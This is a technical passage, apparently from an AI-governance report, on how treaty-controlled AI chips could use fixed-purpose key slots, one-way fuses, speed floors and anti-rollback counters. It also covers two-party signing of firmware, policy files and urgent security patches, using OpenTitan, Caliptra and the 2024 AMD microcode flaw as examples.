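The ban on reading the operator's data is the hardest to enforce, because firmware on the main chip constantly handles that data and a guarantee processor has to see some of it to check that the rules are being followed. Hardware can more easily limit what leaves the chip, for instance by fixing the length and format of the chip's signed reports. The two signers could still agree on firmware that sends data out through the ordinary network connection, so the operator would have to monitor that connection.

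### Key slots with fixed purposes

A chip can recognize what a signer may do by which key made the signature. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the owner has separate keys for signing code, unlocking the chip and approving its transfer to someone else. Another OpenTitan draft has four kinds of key:

- the owner key signs the chip's configuration, which lists the other keys;
- application keys sign the owner's firmware;
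- the unlock key prepares the chip for a new configuration or a new owner;
- the activate key confirms the change.

The chip checks firmware only against the application keys, so it rejects firmware signed with the unlock key. Separate keys can also have different protection. OpenTitan suggests that an owner might keep the owner key offline and require several people to act together to use it, while keeping the activate key online.

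An authority could divide its own work in the same way. It might keep its firmware key in a vault and take it out a few times a year, with several member states present, but keep its license key on a server that signs messages day and night. The license key would be much easier to steal. A thief who got it could keep chips running until the authority switched to a spare key, but could not sign firmware or change a policy.

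An owner of an OpenTitan chip can also limit what the unlock key can do. In the most open mode, the key can prepare the chip for any new owner. In other modes, it can unlock the chip only for the current owner, or not at all. The stricter modes protect the owner if the unlock key is stolen, but they do not restrain the owner, who can use the main key to sign a new configuration with a different mode. The code that applies the modes is in ROM_EXT, the updatable boot stage that the chipmaker signs. On a treaty chip, the slots and their purposes would have to be in the boot ROM.

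### Numeric bounds

For commands that carry a number, the hardware can compare the number with a fixed limit. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, use such a limit in a mathematical model of how the people affected by an AI agent could control its computing budget. More support buys the agent a larger budget, but only up to a safety ceiling, Γ:

budget = min(Γ, amount that the support would buy)

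The same formula works for a treaty license. Suppose the ceiling is 2 × 10^15 clock cycles and someone with the authority's key signs a license for 10^18. At 1.8 GHz, that license would last almost 18 years without the ceiling, but the ceiling would limit it to about 13 days. The ceiling should apply to the total on the chip's meter, or an operator could load ten licenses at once and get ten times the ceiling.

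Chandra and colleagues want flexHEG hardware to enforce the limit Γ. But flexHEG devices accept signed updates to their rules, so if Γ is in the updatable part, whoever can sign the update can raise it. Chandra and colleagues also point out that whoever holds the license key is the governing authority in practice, so a bound on that key limits the institution.

### One-way fuses and missing circuits

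Fuses are useful for permissions that should end permanently. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes how the factory burns fuses to move a chip from testing into production, where the debug tools used in testing no longer work. The designers decided against a temporary debug unlock because an outsider could use it to take over the chip without the processor detecting the attack.

The chipmaker can still examine a faulty chip that a customer returns. It has a secret token for each chip, which moves that chip into a state where debug tools work again. The hardware first erases the owner's code and data. The chip's keys also depend on its state, so the chipmaker cannot recreate the old keys and impersonate the owner. The chip can never go back into production. To stop anyone from guessing a token, the hardware allows a total of 24 state changes, including attempted ones, according to OpenTitan's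 *Theory of Operation*.

A treaty chip could follow the same procedure but require both signatures in place of the chipmaker's token. It could also use the stricter production state that OpenTitan calls PROD_END, from which no chip can return to debugging. This would remove one way the chipmaker might bypass the authority, but it would also make it harder for the chipmaker to learn why chips fail.

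OpenTitan also has a state called SCRAP, in which the chip is completely disabled. Putting a chip in this state does not require the owner's consent. That makes sense for a factory disposing of bad parts, but a treaty chip should lose the command to enter SCRAP before it reaches the operator.

Removing the SCRAP command does not protect a chip if someone can still burn its fuses freely. OpenTitan also shuts down every function when the fuse pattern matches none of its defined states, so anyone who could burn arbitrary fuses could destroy the chip without that command. After manufacture, the circuit that burns fuses should connect only to the fuses that permitted commands need, such as the version counter and the switches to spare keys.

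### OpenTitan's usage constraints

Signers can also restrict a signature to particular chips. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* gives each firmware image fields for a 256-bit device identity, two manufacturing states and the chip's life cycle state, such as testing or production. The signer uses 11 selector bits to mark which values the chip must match. There is one bit for each of the identity's eight parts and one for each of the other three fields.

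The chip does not trust the values in the file. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains that the boot ROM reads the selected values from the chip's own hardware and puts them into the hash:

digest = SHA256(values read from the hardware ‖ rest of the image)

Suppose both parties approve diagnostic firmware for chip 4711 alone. They enter the chip's identity in the image, set all eight selector bits for the identity and sign. On chip 4711, the boot ROM calculates the same hash that they signed, so the signatures match. On chip 4712, the boot ROM inserts 4712, gets a different hash and rejects the image. Editing the identity in the file doesn't help, because the boot ROM does not use that copy. Clearing the selector bits also fails, because the signatures cover them.

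In OpenTitan, test keys work only on chips that are in testing or that a customer has returned, so a leaked test key is useless against chips in production. OpenTitan also lets an owner attach selector bits to an application key, so that all firmware signed with the key must specify a device or a class of devices. The authority could give its inspectors such a key for diagnostic work. Anyone who stole it would have to sign a separate image for each chip.

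Usage constraints control where firmware runs but not what it does. They also depend on the values the factory wrote, so two chips with the same identity will accept the same image. If part of the identity showed which country had bought the chip, the signers could use the constraints to discriminate, writing slower firmware for that country alone. Random identities would at least force them to target that country's chips one by one.

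### Baseline mode

Even with limits on each command, owners may worry that the authority will stop issuing licenses. When a chip's license or rules expire, it falls back to baseline mode, a reduced level of operation that no signer can take away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of the three flexHEG reports, compares this mode to a "bill of rights" for computing.

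The report suggests two kinds of permanent permission. The first would let a chip run any workload as part of a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. The report argues that restricting this use would achieve little, because malicious users can always get a small amount of unrestricted computing elsewhere. The second would let a chip run any workload that certain authorities had once signed as safe, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards. Most chips that serve finished models to users might then need no license. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler baseline, in which the chip runs any program but at reduced speed.

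Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make majority voting on the rules easier to accept, because an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would tolerate being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

The flexHEG paper's main objection is that nobody can force an operator to fix a fault in the baseline. Suppose the cluster check misreads a new type of network card and treats 10,000 connected chips as 1,250 separate clusters of eight. The operator can then train a large model without a license and has a strong incentive to refuse the patch. Permanent approval of workloads has a similar problem, since people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. A state that could approve its own workloads might also undermine the common rules.

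The more the baseline has to check, the more serious this objection is. A chip needs complicated code to work out the size of its cluster and the speed of its outside connection, and such code usually has bugs. A speed floor needs only a short table of settings, all of which engineers can test. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rules to be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices, but a speed floor looks feasible much sooner.

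### Ratchets

A ratchet lets the rules on a chip become looser but never stricter. If P(R) is the set of computations that rules R permit, the chip accepts new rules R′ only when

P(R) ⊆ P(R′)

A chip that accepts new rules only if they permit everything the old ones did protects owners from a signer who offers generous rules at sale and tightens them later. If the rule is a single number, such as a cap on training runs, the chip only has to confirm that the new cap is at least as high as the old one. But rules can also be written as programs, and no general method can decide whether one program permits everything another does.

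Aarne and Petrie avoid this problem by letting the operator decide whether to install firmware updates. An operator that isn't forced to update will install only the versions that benefit it. Licenses in such a system could not require a minimum firmware version, because that would force updates.

But closing a loophole also makes the rules stricter. If version 8 fails to count 8-bit arithmetic and version 9 counts it, version 9 forbids some training runs that version 8 allowed. A ratchet would reject version 9, and an operator free to choose would not install it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that security flaws in the original firmware could therefore remain. The authority also could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, even though better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original cap dangerous.

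They suggest that ratchets might be useful after a major AI accident, when states agree that the risk is real but not on its extent. New chips could start with a ban on all large workloads and gain exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. Operators who refused updates could face some pressure if the other chips in the system shared advanced models only with chips that could prove they had recent firmware. This would not affect an operator who already had the models it wanted.

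A ratchet on the signers' powers has fewer drawbacks than one on the chip's rules. PROD_END, for example, permanently removes a way to open debug access but leaves the authority free to tighten a training limit.

### Rules about later rules

The most ambitious proposal would let current rules restrict future ones. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted chips to reject any update that weakened their owners' privacy, such as one that made the chips report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that early versions probably can't do this.

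Designers would need a formal language for writing rules, broad enough for rules that no one has thought of yet but simple enough for engineers to prove what a rule cannot do. They would have to use it to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly. They would also need a layer of firmware that enforces these definitions and that nobody can update, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Even if all this worked, the states with power over the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

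Fairness is particularly difficult to define. The boot ROM could reject any policy that names a country or a device. But Aarne and Petrie note that a majority could still slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, without naming the state or any device. A ban on rules that affect some states more than others would go too far, because it would also block a limit on clusters of more than 50,000 chips, which affects only the states that have them. Whether that limit is fair depends on the reason for it, which the chip cannot assess. Voting rules that require states' consent would probably protect them better.

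The report recommends using flexHEG devices mainly to prove what their owners have done, and leaving out forced updates. This would protect owners well, but the authority would lose much of its ability to enforce new rules.

### A key that can slow a chip to 20% but no further

Suppose the authority's license key can set a chip's speed between 20% and 100%. Each license has a three-bit speed field, and a table in the boot ROM translates its eight possible values into 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The table has no entry for zero, and the chip has no circuit that could set its speed to zero. Ma, Forzani and colleagues use a similar selector with preset levels in their throttling design, and note that the presets for limiting the cache could be stored in read-only memory.

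The chip must also run at 20% when it has no license, or the authority could force it below the floor by refusing to issue one. Operators control which messages reach their chips, so they can block an order to slow down. The order would then take effect only when the current license ran out.

The table should control the chip's main clock, because a floor on one part of the memory system does not guarantee a minimum speed. The memory limits that Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated slow some kinds of work far more than others. The authority should also have no second way to slow the chip. If it could reduce the clock to 20% and then impose a memory limit that cut performance by another 63%, the chip might run at about 7% of its normal performance. Other policies need floors too, since a limit of one chip per cluster would stop almost all large-scale training even if each chip ran at full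 speed.

With these precautions, the floor protects owners from a thief, a hostile majority or a breakdown of the authority. An operator with 100,000 chips would keep the computing power of 20,000. If hospitals and other essential services needed 15,000, they could continue, though each answer might take up to five times as long. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling to be political, because whoever held the power to disable chips would have leverage over other states, and many of them would not accept that. A floor reduces this leverage, but the threat of an 80% cut would still be powerful.

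The authority gives up the ability to stop a violation. Suppose the same operator gets around the rule that counts operations and starts an illegal training run. The table shows how long 100,000 H100 chips would need for 10^26 operations at their peak 8-bit speed, though real training runs are slower.

| Speed floor | Remaining computing power | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 100,000 chips | 6 days |
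| 20% | 20,000 chips | 29 days |
| 5% | 5,000 chips | 117 days |
| 1% | 1,000 chips | 19 months |

An operator could also prepare for a slowdown by buying more chips, since 500,000 chips at 20% do the work of 100,000 at full speed. Petrie and Aarne make the general point that a high minimum speed weakens enforcement, while a very low one is hardly better than none. A minimum of 20% could work for a treaty that allows inspectors into a data center within a few weeks. If inspectors might never get in, the minimum would have to be closer to 1%, which would not keep many hospitals running. Allowing 20% only in small clusters would protect most everyday uses and still block large training runs, but the chip would again depend on a cluster check that nobody could force the operator to repair.

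## Preventing a return to old firmware when two parties sign

Limits in the boot ROM survive any change of firmware, but most of a treaty's rules will be in the firmware. Suppose the chipmaker and the authority both signed version 8, then found that it fails to count 8-bit arithmetic and released version 9 to fix it. Because signatures on firmware do not expire, an operator who kept version 8 can load it again, pass both signature checks and train past the treaty's limit.

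Returning a chip to firmware from before the treaty is worse than returning it to a later version because, as Petrie points out, a chip running a signed version without the license check needs no licenses at all.

The usual defense is an anti-rollback counter. Each firmware image has a security version number, and the chip stores a minimum that can only rise. The chip won't start an image below that minimum, so once the minimum is 9, version 8 fails even though both signatures are valid. Phones use the same method. Android's *Verified Boot* explains that accepting only newer versions helps keep an exploit from becoming persistent. AI chips probably have such a counter already, since Nvidia's product brief for the H100, quoted by Petrie, lists rollback protection as a feature.

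### Caliptra's counters

In Caliptra, both parties' signatures cover the security version, so an operator cannot relabel version 8 as version 9. The chip stores the minimum version it will accept in fuses. Three burned fuses in a row mean a minimum of 3, and raising the minimum by one burns one more fuse. If the power fails during a step, the count cannot fall, and the chip finishes the step the next time it starts. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends using three fuses for each step and counting the step if any of them is burned, because a faulty fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 (unburned) than to turn into a 1 (burned).

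CHIPS Alliance requires each separately signed boot stage to have its own counter, with room for at least 64 steps. Caliptra's own firmware now has one 128-bit counter, and the manifest that lists the chip's other firmware has another.

An image can also set a minimum below its own version. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a release with security version 10 sets the minimum at 7, so the operator can go back to versions 7 through 9 if the new release causes problems. Caliptra offers this choice for other components on the chip, but for its own firmware it raises the counter to the full version of any newer image that passes the checks.

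Another fuse turns the protection off, for manufacturers that prefer to block old firmware with a separate component outside Caliptra. The main specification allows them to burn this fuse in the factory or in the field, but the anti-rollback specification prohibits burning it on production devices.

A treaty should use the stricter rule, and nobody should control this fuse once the chip leaves the factory. A chipmaker that could burn it could bring back version 8 on its own. The two parties acting together don't need it either, because they can release old code again under a new version number. Inspectors at final test should confirm that the fuse is unburned and that no command can burn it.

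### Who may raise the minimum

A single signer both approves firmware and decides when to retire it. When two parties sign, raising the minimum firmware version a chip will accept cancels both parties' approval of older versions.

The simplest arrangement is one shared counter that sets the minimum firmware version and that either party can raise with a signed command. The authority could then block firmware that has a loophole without waiting for the chipmaker. But either party could also raise the minimum above every existing version, and the chips would fail at their next restart.

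Giving each signer a counter, c_V and c_A, and enforcing the higher value does not solve this:

c = max(c_V, c_A)

Either party can still stop the chips, and the only benefit of the counters is being able to tell which party did it. Enforcing the lower value works better, because the minimum allowed firmware version then rises only when both parties have raised their counters. However, either party can keep a flawed version in use by refusing to raise its own counter.

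A jointly signed command has the same effect with one set of fuses. It stops sabotage by one party but not a shared mistake. If someone types 112 instead of 12 and both parties sign, a chip with a 128-step counter will burn 112 of its steps and reject all existing firmware. The safest arrangement puts the new minimum version in a jointly signed firmware image and applies it only after that image has started successfully.

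| Rule for raising the minimum | Can one party stop the chips? | Can one party keep an old version in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, either party may raise it | Yes | No |
| One counter each, higher value in force | Yes, but the counters show who did it | No |
| One counter each, lower value in force | No | Yes |
| Jointly signed command | No, but both can do it by mistake | Yes |
| Jointly signed image that has started successfully | No | Yes |

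If each party signs a different part of the software, each part can have its own counter that stores the minimum acceptable version. Android allows this when a phone maker delegates part of the software to another company. That part has its own key and counter, and the phone rejects the software unless every part meets its minimum. Either company can still disable the phone by setting its minimum too high.

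Such a mistake is easier to repair on OpenTitan, which keeps the minimum firmware version for the owner's boot stage in flash memory. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* documents a request that sets this minimum, and the owner can reset it later. An authority in the owner's role could use the reset to undo an error, but someone who stole its key could use it to bring back a flawed version, so fuses are safer for a treaty.

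### The deadlock at version 12

Suppose every chip runs version 11, which both parties have signed, and the minimum is 11. The chipmaker finishes version 12 and signs it, but the authority's reviewers want two more weeks. If the chipmaker can raise the minimum alone, it can set it to 12 today. The chips then need an image that satisfies

n ≥ 12 **and** a valid signature from V **and** a valid signature from A

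If the chipmaker raises the minimum firmware version to 12 before the authority has signed version 12, the chips have no firmware they can start. Version 11 is too old, and version 12 lacks the authority's signature. Chips that are already running continue only until their next restart. The authority must either approve version 12 without finishing its review or leave the chips unable to start. The authority could put the same pressure on the chipmaker by raising the minimum itself and signing only the version it prefers.

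Nobody can lower the counter once it has gone up. The remedy, as CHIPS Alliance notes, is a new release with a version number at least as high as the minimum. The release doesn't need new code, so the parties could renumber version 11's code as 12, sign it and send it out. But both parties must sign, and they may not do so during a dispute.

To prevent the deadlock, the chip should raise its minimum to m only if

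- the running image has valid signatures from both parties;
- the signed part of that image asks for a minimum of m;
- the image's own security version is at least m;
- the image has started successfully on this chip.

Under this rule, the running image's version n is always at least the counter's minimum c, so the counter can never block every image on the chip. In the example, version 12 never starts without the authority's signature, so the minimum stays at 11.

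Caliptra already follows much of this rule. Only its boot ROM burns the version fuses, and only for images that have passed the signature checks. The ROM also rejects any component list that requests a minimum version higher than its own. If the authority held the owner's slot, the minimum for Caliptra's own firmware could not rise above the newest jointly signed version. But CHIPS Alliance lets each chipmaker decide how the fuses can be accessed in the field, so the authority would have to confirm that the chip has no other way to burn them.

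Caliptra also burns the fuse before the new firmware has run. If version 12 has both signatures but crashes a second after it starts, the chip can no longer return to version 11. A treaty chip could spread the change over two starts. On the first start, the boot ROM runs version 12 but leaves the minimum version at 11. Version 12 tests itself, accepts a license and sets a flag. On the next start, the boot ROM finds the flag, checks the image again and burns the fuse. Setting the flag wrongly does little harm, because the boot ROM takes the new minimum from the signed image. An operator might clear the flag to keep version 11 available, so the authority should ask for proof that the fuse counter has advanced.

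While version 11 remains available, Caliptra can at least keep newer secrets from it. CHIPS Alliance describes a chain of keys, one for each security version, in which

K_11 = f(K_12)

and f is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Version 12 can calculate K_11 and read older data, but version 11 cannot calculate K_12. This is most useful for secrets that exist only on the chip, such as a key for joining an encrypted cluster. An operator with another copy of a secret loses nothing by going back.

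Revoking a key can cause the same deadlock without moving the counter. If the chipmaker revokes the key it used to sign version 11, that version fails until the chipmaker signs it again with a spare key. In Caliptra, the authority has to sign again too, because the jointly signed header states which of the chipmaker's keys is in use. The chip should therefore revoke a key only after it has started an image signed with the replacement. This delay is tolerable because someone who stole the chipmaker's old key would still need the authority's signature.

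### Minimum versions in licenses

A counter keeps an operator from returning to old firmware but does not make the operator update. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put a minimum firmware version in each license, and the chip would stop if its firmware were older.

Suppose the authority requires version 12 in every license it issues from June 1. An operator who received a license on May 31 can stay on version 11 until that license runs out. If each chip also has two unused licenses, the operator can stay on version 11 three times as long. The last two columns of the table are for a fleet of 100,000 H100 chips, and the computing figures assume the chips run at their peak 8-bit speed.

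| License length | Longest stay on version 11 | With two unused licenses | Operations under one license per chip | Licenses needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | 21 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.2 million |
| One month (30 days) | 30 days | 90 days | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 million |
| Three months (90 days) | 90 days | 270 days | 1.5 × 10^27 | 400,000 |

If renewal dates are spread evenly and no chip has unused licenses, the average chip has to update after half the time in the second column. Even weekly licenses allow more than 10^26 operations on the old firmware, so they limit the damage from a loophole but do not prevent it. If licenses count clock cycles instead of days, an operator can stay on version 11 longer by switching chips off, but gets no extra computing.

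The authority can reasonably set the license minimum alone. It can already stop chips by withholding licenses, so setting the minimum gives it no new power over them. Mistakes are also easy to correct. If an official enters too high a number, the chips stop working only until they receive a new license, whereas the same error in the fuses is permanent.

The license minimum cannot replace the counter, though, because firmware from before the licensing system never reads a license, and a later version may have a bug in its license check. Only the boot ROM's comparison can block these versions. Petrie proposes that operators raise the counter when they first install the licensing firmware, and that the factory raise it on new chips.

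Aarne and Petrie propose that the firmware itself expire. If the parties then cannot agree on a new version, some of them can sign an extension for the old one. A state could publicly approve a stricter version, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centers. Licenses have a similar weakness if one official can issue some with an outdated minimum firmware version. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that number everything they sign and do not sign conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research. Requiring signatures from several member states would make secret licenses harder to issue.

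### The advantage of updating last

Aarne and Petrie point out that blocking rollback gives an advantage to whoever updates last. Suppose version 12 closes the 8-bit loophole and licenses last a month. One state installs it on the first day, and its rival waits until day 29. For four weeks only the rival can train past the limit, and the first state cannot respond in kind because the rollback counters in its chips have advanced. Allowing rollback would let the first state respond, but it would also let any operator install version 12, report the update and go back to version 11.

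Shorter licenses narrow the gap. The authority could also set the same end date for all licenses it issues before a change, or grant smaller allowances if the chips count cycles, so that operators have to update at about the same time.

Another option is to separate installing a rule from activating it. Version 12 would contain the corrected count but keep using the old one until a new policy file activated the correction. The authority would issue that file once nearly every chip had reported running version 12 with a minimum allowed version of 12. Everyone would have the loophole for a little longer, but no state would be the only one with it for more than one license period. This would be a poor way to fix a security hole, because attackers could find the hole by comparing the two versions before the fix was activated.

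### Proof that the counter has moved

A chip that reports firmware version 12 can return to version 11 at its next restart unless the minimum version set in its fuses is 12. An attestation therefore has to include the minimum as well as the running version.

Caliptra's certificates include both numbers and a hash that covers the fuse that turns off the protection. If that fuse is burned, CHIPS Alliance also has the chip record a minimum of 0 in its startup measurements. Petrie suggests adding the minimum to a chip's reports if they omit it.

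A report of a chip's minimum firmware version stays useful for longer than a report of the version it is running, because the operator may change the running version an hour later, while a minimum of 12 can never go back to 11. Each increase in the minimum needs only one report per chip, provided that the chip's identity is genuine and nobody has tampered with the fuses.

Chips that send no report are a bigger problem. Aarne and Petrie describe an operator who claims some chips were lost in transit but has moved them to a secret data center. The chips' counters may still be at 11. The authority can refuse to license missing chips, which will then stop working when their last licenses run out.

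### Policy files

A policy file needs its own counter. Suppose policy 30 allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations, and policy 31 halves the limit. Both are for firmware version 12, so the firmware counter accepts either, and an operator could reload policy 30. Setting the policy counter's minimum to 31 prevents this. Policy numbers indicate order of issue, not strictness, so if the authority wants to restore the old limit, it issues policy 32 with the same contents as policy 30.

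Caliptra has a comparable file, a list of minimum versions for the chip's components. CHIPS Alliance gives this list its own counter to block a return to an older list. But if the firmware image contains no list, the chip skips the component checks. A treaty chip should instead fall back to baseline mode if its policy is missing.

Policies will probably change more often than firmware. If each new policy used one fuse step, one policy a month would use up 64 steps in five years and four months. Putting the minimum policy number in each license uses no fuses, but an operator can keep the old policy until the current license runs out. The authority could save fuses for serious errors, such as a policy that accidentally set no limit at all. The chip should burn the fuse only after it has loaded a valid policy with the new number. Otherwise, it could end up with no policy it can accept.

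### Making the fuse steps last

The supply of firmware steps is limited too, and CHIPS Alliance expects chipmakers to use them sparingly. A chip with 64 steps and a working life of eight years can use an average of eight a year. Raising the minimum every month would take 96 steps over those eight years. Other components may have far fewer steps, since CHIPS Alliance's sample settings give each only eight. Components that always update together can share a set of fuses, but then they must also share a minimum.

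The parties can save steps by keeping the security version separate from the release number. Releases 12.1 to 12.9, for example, could all have the same security version if they only fix networking and power problems. The parties would raise the security version only when an older release would let someone break a treaty rule or attack the chip. Four planned increases a year would use 32 steps in eight years and leave another 32 for emergencies.

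A single image could still waste the supply by jumping from 12 to 64. The boot ROM could limit each image to a few steps, although a chip that had spent years in a warehouse would then have to install several releases in turn.

When the chip's counter runs out of steps, the chip keeps enforcing its last minimum firmware version but cannot retire any later version. The authority would have to retire later versions through licenses that require a minimum release number. Selling the chip does not reset its counter, so the buyer of a used chip should check how many steps are left.

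## Urgent security patches that need two signatures

Most firmware releases can wait while the authority reads them, but a patch for a serious security flaw has to go out fast, and the chipmaker will want to keep the flaw secret until then. The authority should not sign code it has not examined, but examining the code delays the patch and reveals the flaw to people whose own governments might like to use it. If the authority signed urgent patches unread, though, a dishonest chipmaker could get a loophole signed by submitting it as an urgent patch.

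The harm from delaying a patch depends on who gains from the flaw. If outsiders can use it to steal an AI developer's model, the operator wants the patch immediately and will blame the treaty for every day of review. If the flaw lets the operator run chips without metering, the operator is the attacker and may not install the patch until its license requires it. Early notice to member states about that kind of flaw would reach some of the parties most likely to exploit it.

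### From the first report to the last patched chip

Technology companies generally follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they publish on an agreed date. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker cannot ignore them. With two signers, a patch goes through these stages:

1. **Report.** The researcher tells the chipmaker, and perhaps the authority.
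2. **Fix.** Engineers find the cause, write the patch and test it.
3. **Review.** The authority examines the patch.
4. **Signature.** Both parties sign. This could take days if the authority keeps its key in a vault and several states must send someone to open it.
5. **Release.** Operators receive the patch. Anyone who gets a copy can compare it with the old version and work out what was wrong.
6. **Installation.** Operators try the patch on a few machines, then restart the rest.
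7. **Minimum version.** Each chip raises its minimum so that the flawed version cannot return.

Suppose developing the patch takes 30 days and installing it takes 21. The authority's review adds 14 days if it starts when the patch is ready, but only 2 if its reviewers work alongside the engineers from the start. In the table, exposure is the number of days when attackers know about the flaw and some chips still lack the patch.

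| | Chipmaker signs alone | Review after the fix | Review alongside the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 32 |
| Last chip patched | Day 51 | Day 65 | Day 53 |
| Exposure if attackers know from day 0 | 51 days | 65 days | 53 days |
| Exposure if the flaw leaks on day 30 | 21 days | 35 days | 23 days |
| Exposure if the secret holds until release | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days |
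| Time reviewers know before release | None | 14 days | 32 days |

Working alongside the engineers saves 12 days, but the reviewers then have to keep the secret for 32 days instead of 14. If n states know about the flaw and each has a 2% chance of leaking or using it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

This is about 18% for ten states and about 6% for three. The authority therefore has good reason to limit urgent reviews to a few people and tell the other members only when the patch is released. States left out will dislike this, so the members should agree in advance on who reviews and how the job rotates.

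Shortening installation is better than shortening review. Cutting installation from 21 days to 7 saves as much time as abolishing the 14-day review, and it helps even if nobody leaks the secret.

### The AMD microcode flaw

Thirty days for a fix may be optimistic. In 2024, Google researchers found a flaw in how some AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, let anyone with administrator rights on a machine load microcode that AMD had not approved. A similar flaw in an AI chip could make both signatures worthless until the chip had the patch.

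On September 25, 2024, Google reported a flaw in AMD's microcode signature verification. AMD gave its customers a confidential fix 83 days later, on December 17, and the companies disclosed the flaw after another 48 days, on February 3, 2025. These dates come from Google's notice, which Solar Designer (2025) reposted to a security mailing list as *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. (The notice incorrectly gives the second interval as 46 days.) A 14-day review would have added about a tenth to the 131 days between report and disclosure.

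On January 21, Google researcher Tavis Ormandy pointed out that a computer maker appeared to have leaked the patch early on a public download page. Ormandy had helped find the flaw, yet he wrote that "this is the first time I've been allowed to see the patch". When asked whether the fix worked, he could not yet say. An authority that had to sign the patch would have needed much better access than Ormandy had.

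AMD had shared the fix with computer makers because they had to build it into their products. AI chips have fewer such intermediaries, but cloud companies and server makers would still want early copies. Member states therefore might not be the most likely source of a leak.

AMD rated the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. Its bulletin lists fixes dated mid-December 2024 for four generations of server processors, but gives targets of April and May 2025 for a newer server line and an older embedded one. AMD added the newer server line to the list of affected products only on April 7, two months after disclosure. An authority should expect to sign several patches for one flaw and ask early which other chips share the faulty code.

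Google called the long wait a "one-off exception" to its usual policy, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. It held back the full technical details for 30 more days, until March 5. An authority could do the same, giving the details to all its members when a patch is released and to the public a month later.

### How fast attackers move

The security company Mandiant estimates the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack that uses it. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026) reports that this average has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, which means attacks now begin, on average, a week before a patch is available.

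A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that negative average. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025. Attacks on 29% of known exploited flaws had begun by the day the flaw was published. For the rest, defenders had at least some time to act between publication and the first known attack.

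Defenders have less time to patch flaws than they used to. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). In the example timeline, a flaw that reached the list five days after publication would be there 16 days before the last chip was patched.

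These figures all describe the small minority of flaws that attackers use. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that researchers knew of attacks on only 1,363 of 100,000 flaws published in 2026, or 1.4%. Attackers also concentrated on equipment at the edges of networks, which is far easier to reach than the firmware of an AI chip. But an operator who used a flaw to break a treaty rule on its own chips would probably not appear in these counts, because no victim would report it.

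### What a hurried patch can break

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that many organizations were rushing at the time to patch flaws that AI tools had found. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected.

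Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. A second signer might catch some of the resulting mistakes, but a short review will not catch all of them. Microsoft traced an outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, so the fault took months to appear.

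A bad patch is harder to replace when two parties have to sign the replacement. The authority should therefore keep its signers on call for several days after an urgent release. An operator with 100,000 chips could patch 1,000 first and wait a day or two before patching the rest.

### How many patches to expect

If emergencies were rare, the authority could call its experts together for each one. Nvidia's record suggests that it would need permanent staff.

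Nvidia issued at least five security bulletins for its GPU drivers between July 2025 and September 2026, or about one every three and a half months. CIRCL, a computer security center in Luxembourg, lists one from July 24, 2025. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of October 9 covered six flaws, and another *Security Bulletin* (2026) followed on January 28. The May 19 bulletin covered 14 flaws, the worst with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

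The bulletin of September 30, 2026 covered 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the GPU drivers and related firmware, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium severity. The other 16 were in software for sharing GPUs among virtual machines, and one of those scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). The tracking site stack.watch lists 418 flaws across all Nvidia products in 2026 up to mid-November, about nine a week, compared with 174 in all of 2025.

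Many of these flaws were in software on the host computer, which the authority would not have to sign. Even so, a growing number of reported flaws probably means more urgent firmware patches too.

Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, already tests new Nvidia drivers before approving them for use with its products. Its notice *January 2026* (2026) appeared 13 days after the corresponding Nvidia bulletin. *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) appeared 41 days after an earlier bulletin. The company may have finished its tests sooner, and it checks only that its software works with the driver. Searching a patch for hidden loopholes is harder, so 14 days is a reasonable, perhaps low, guess for how long reviewers would need if they saw the patch only once it was finished.

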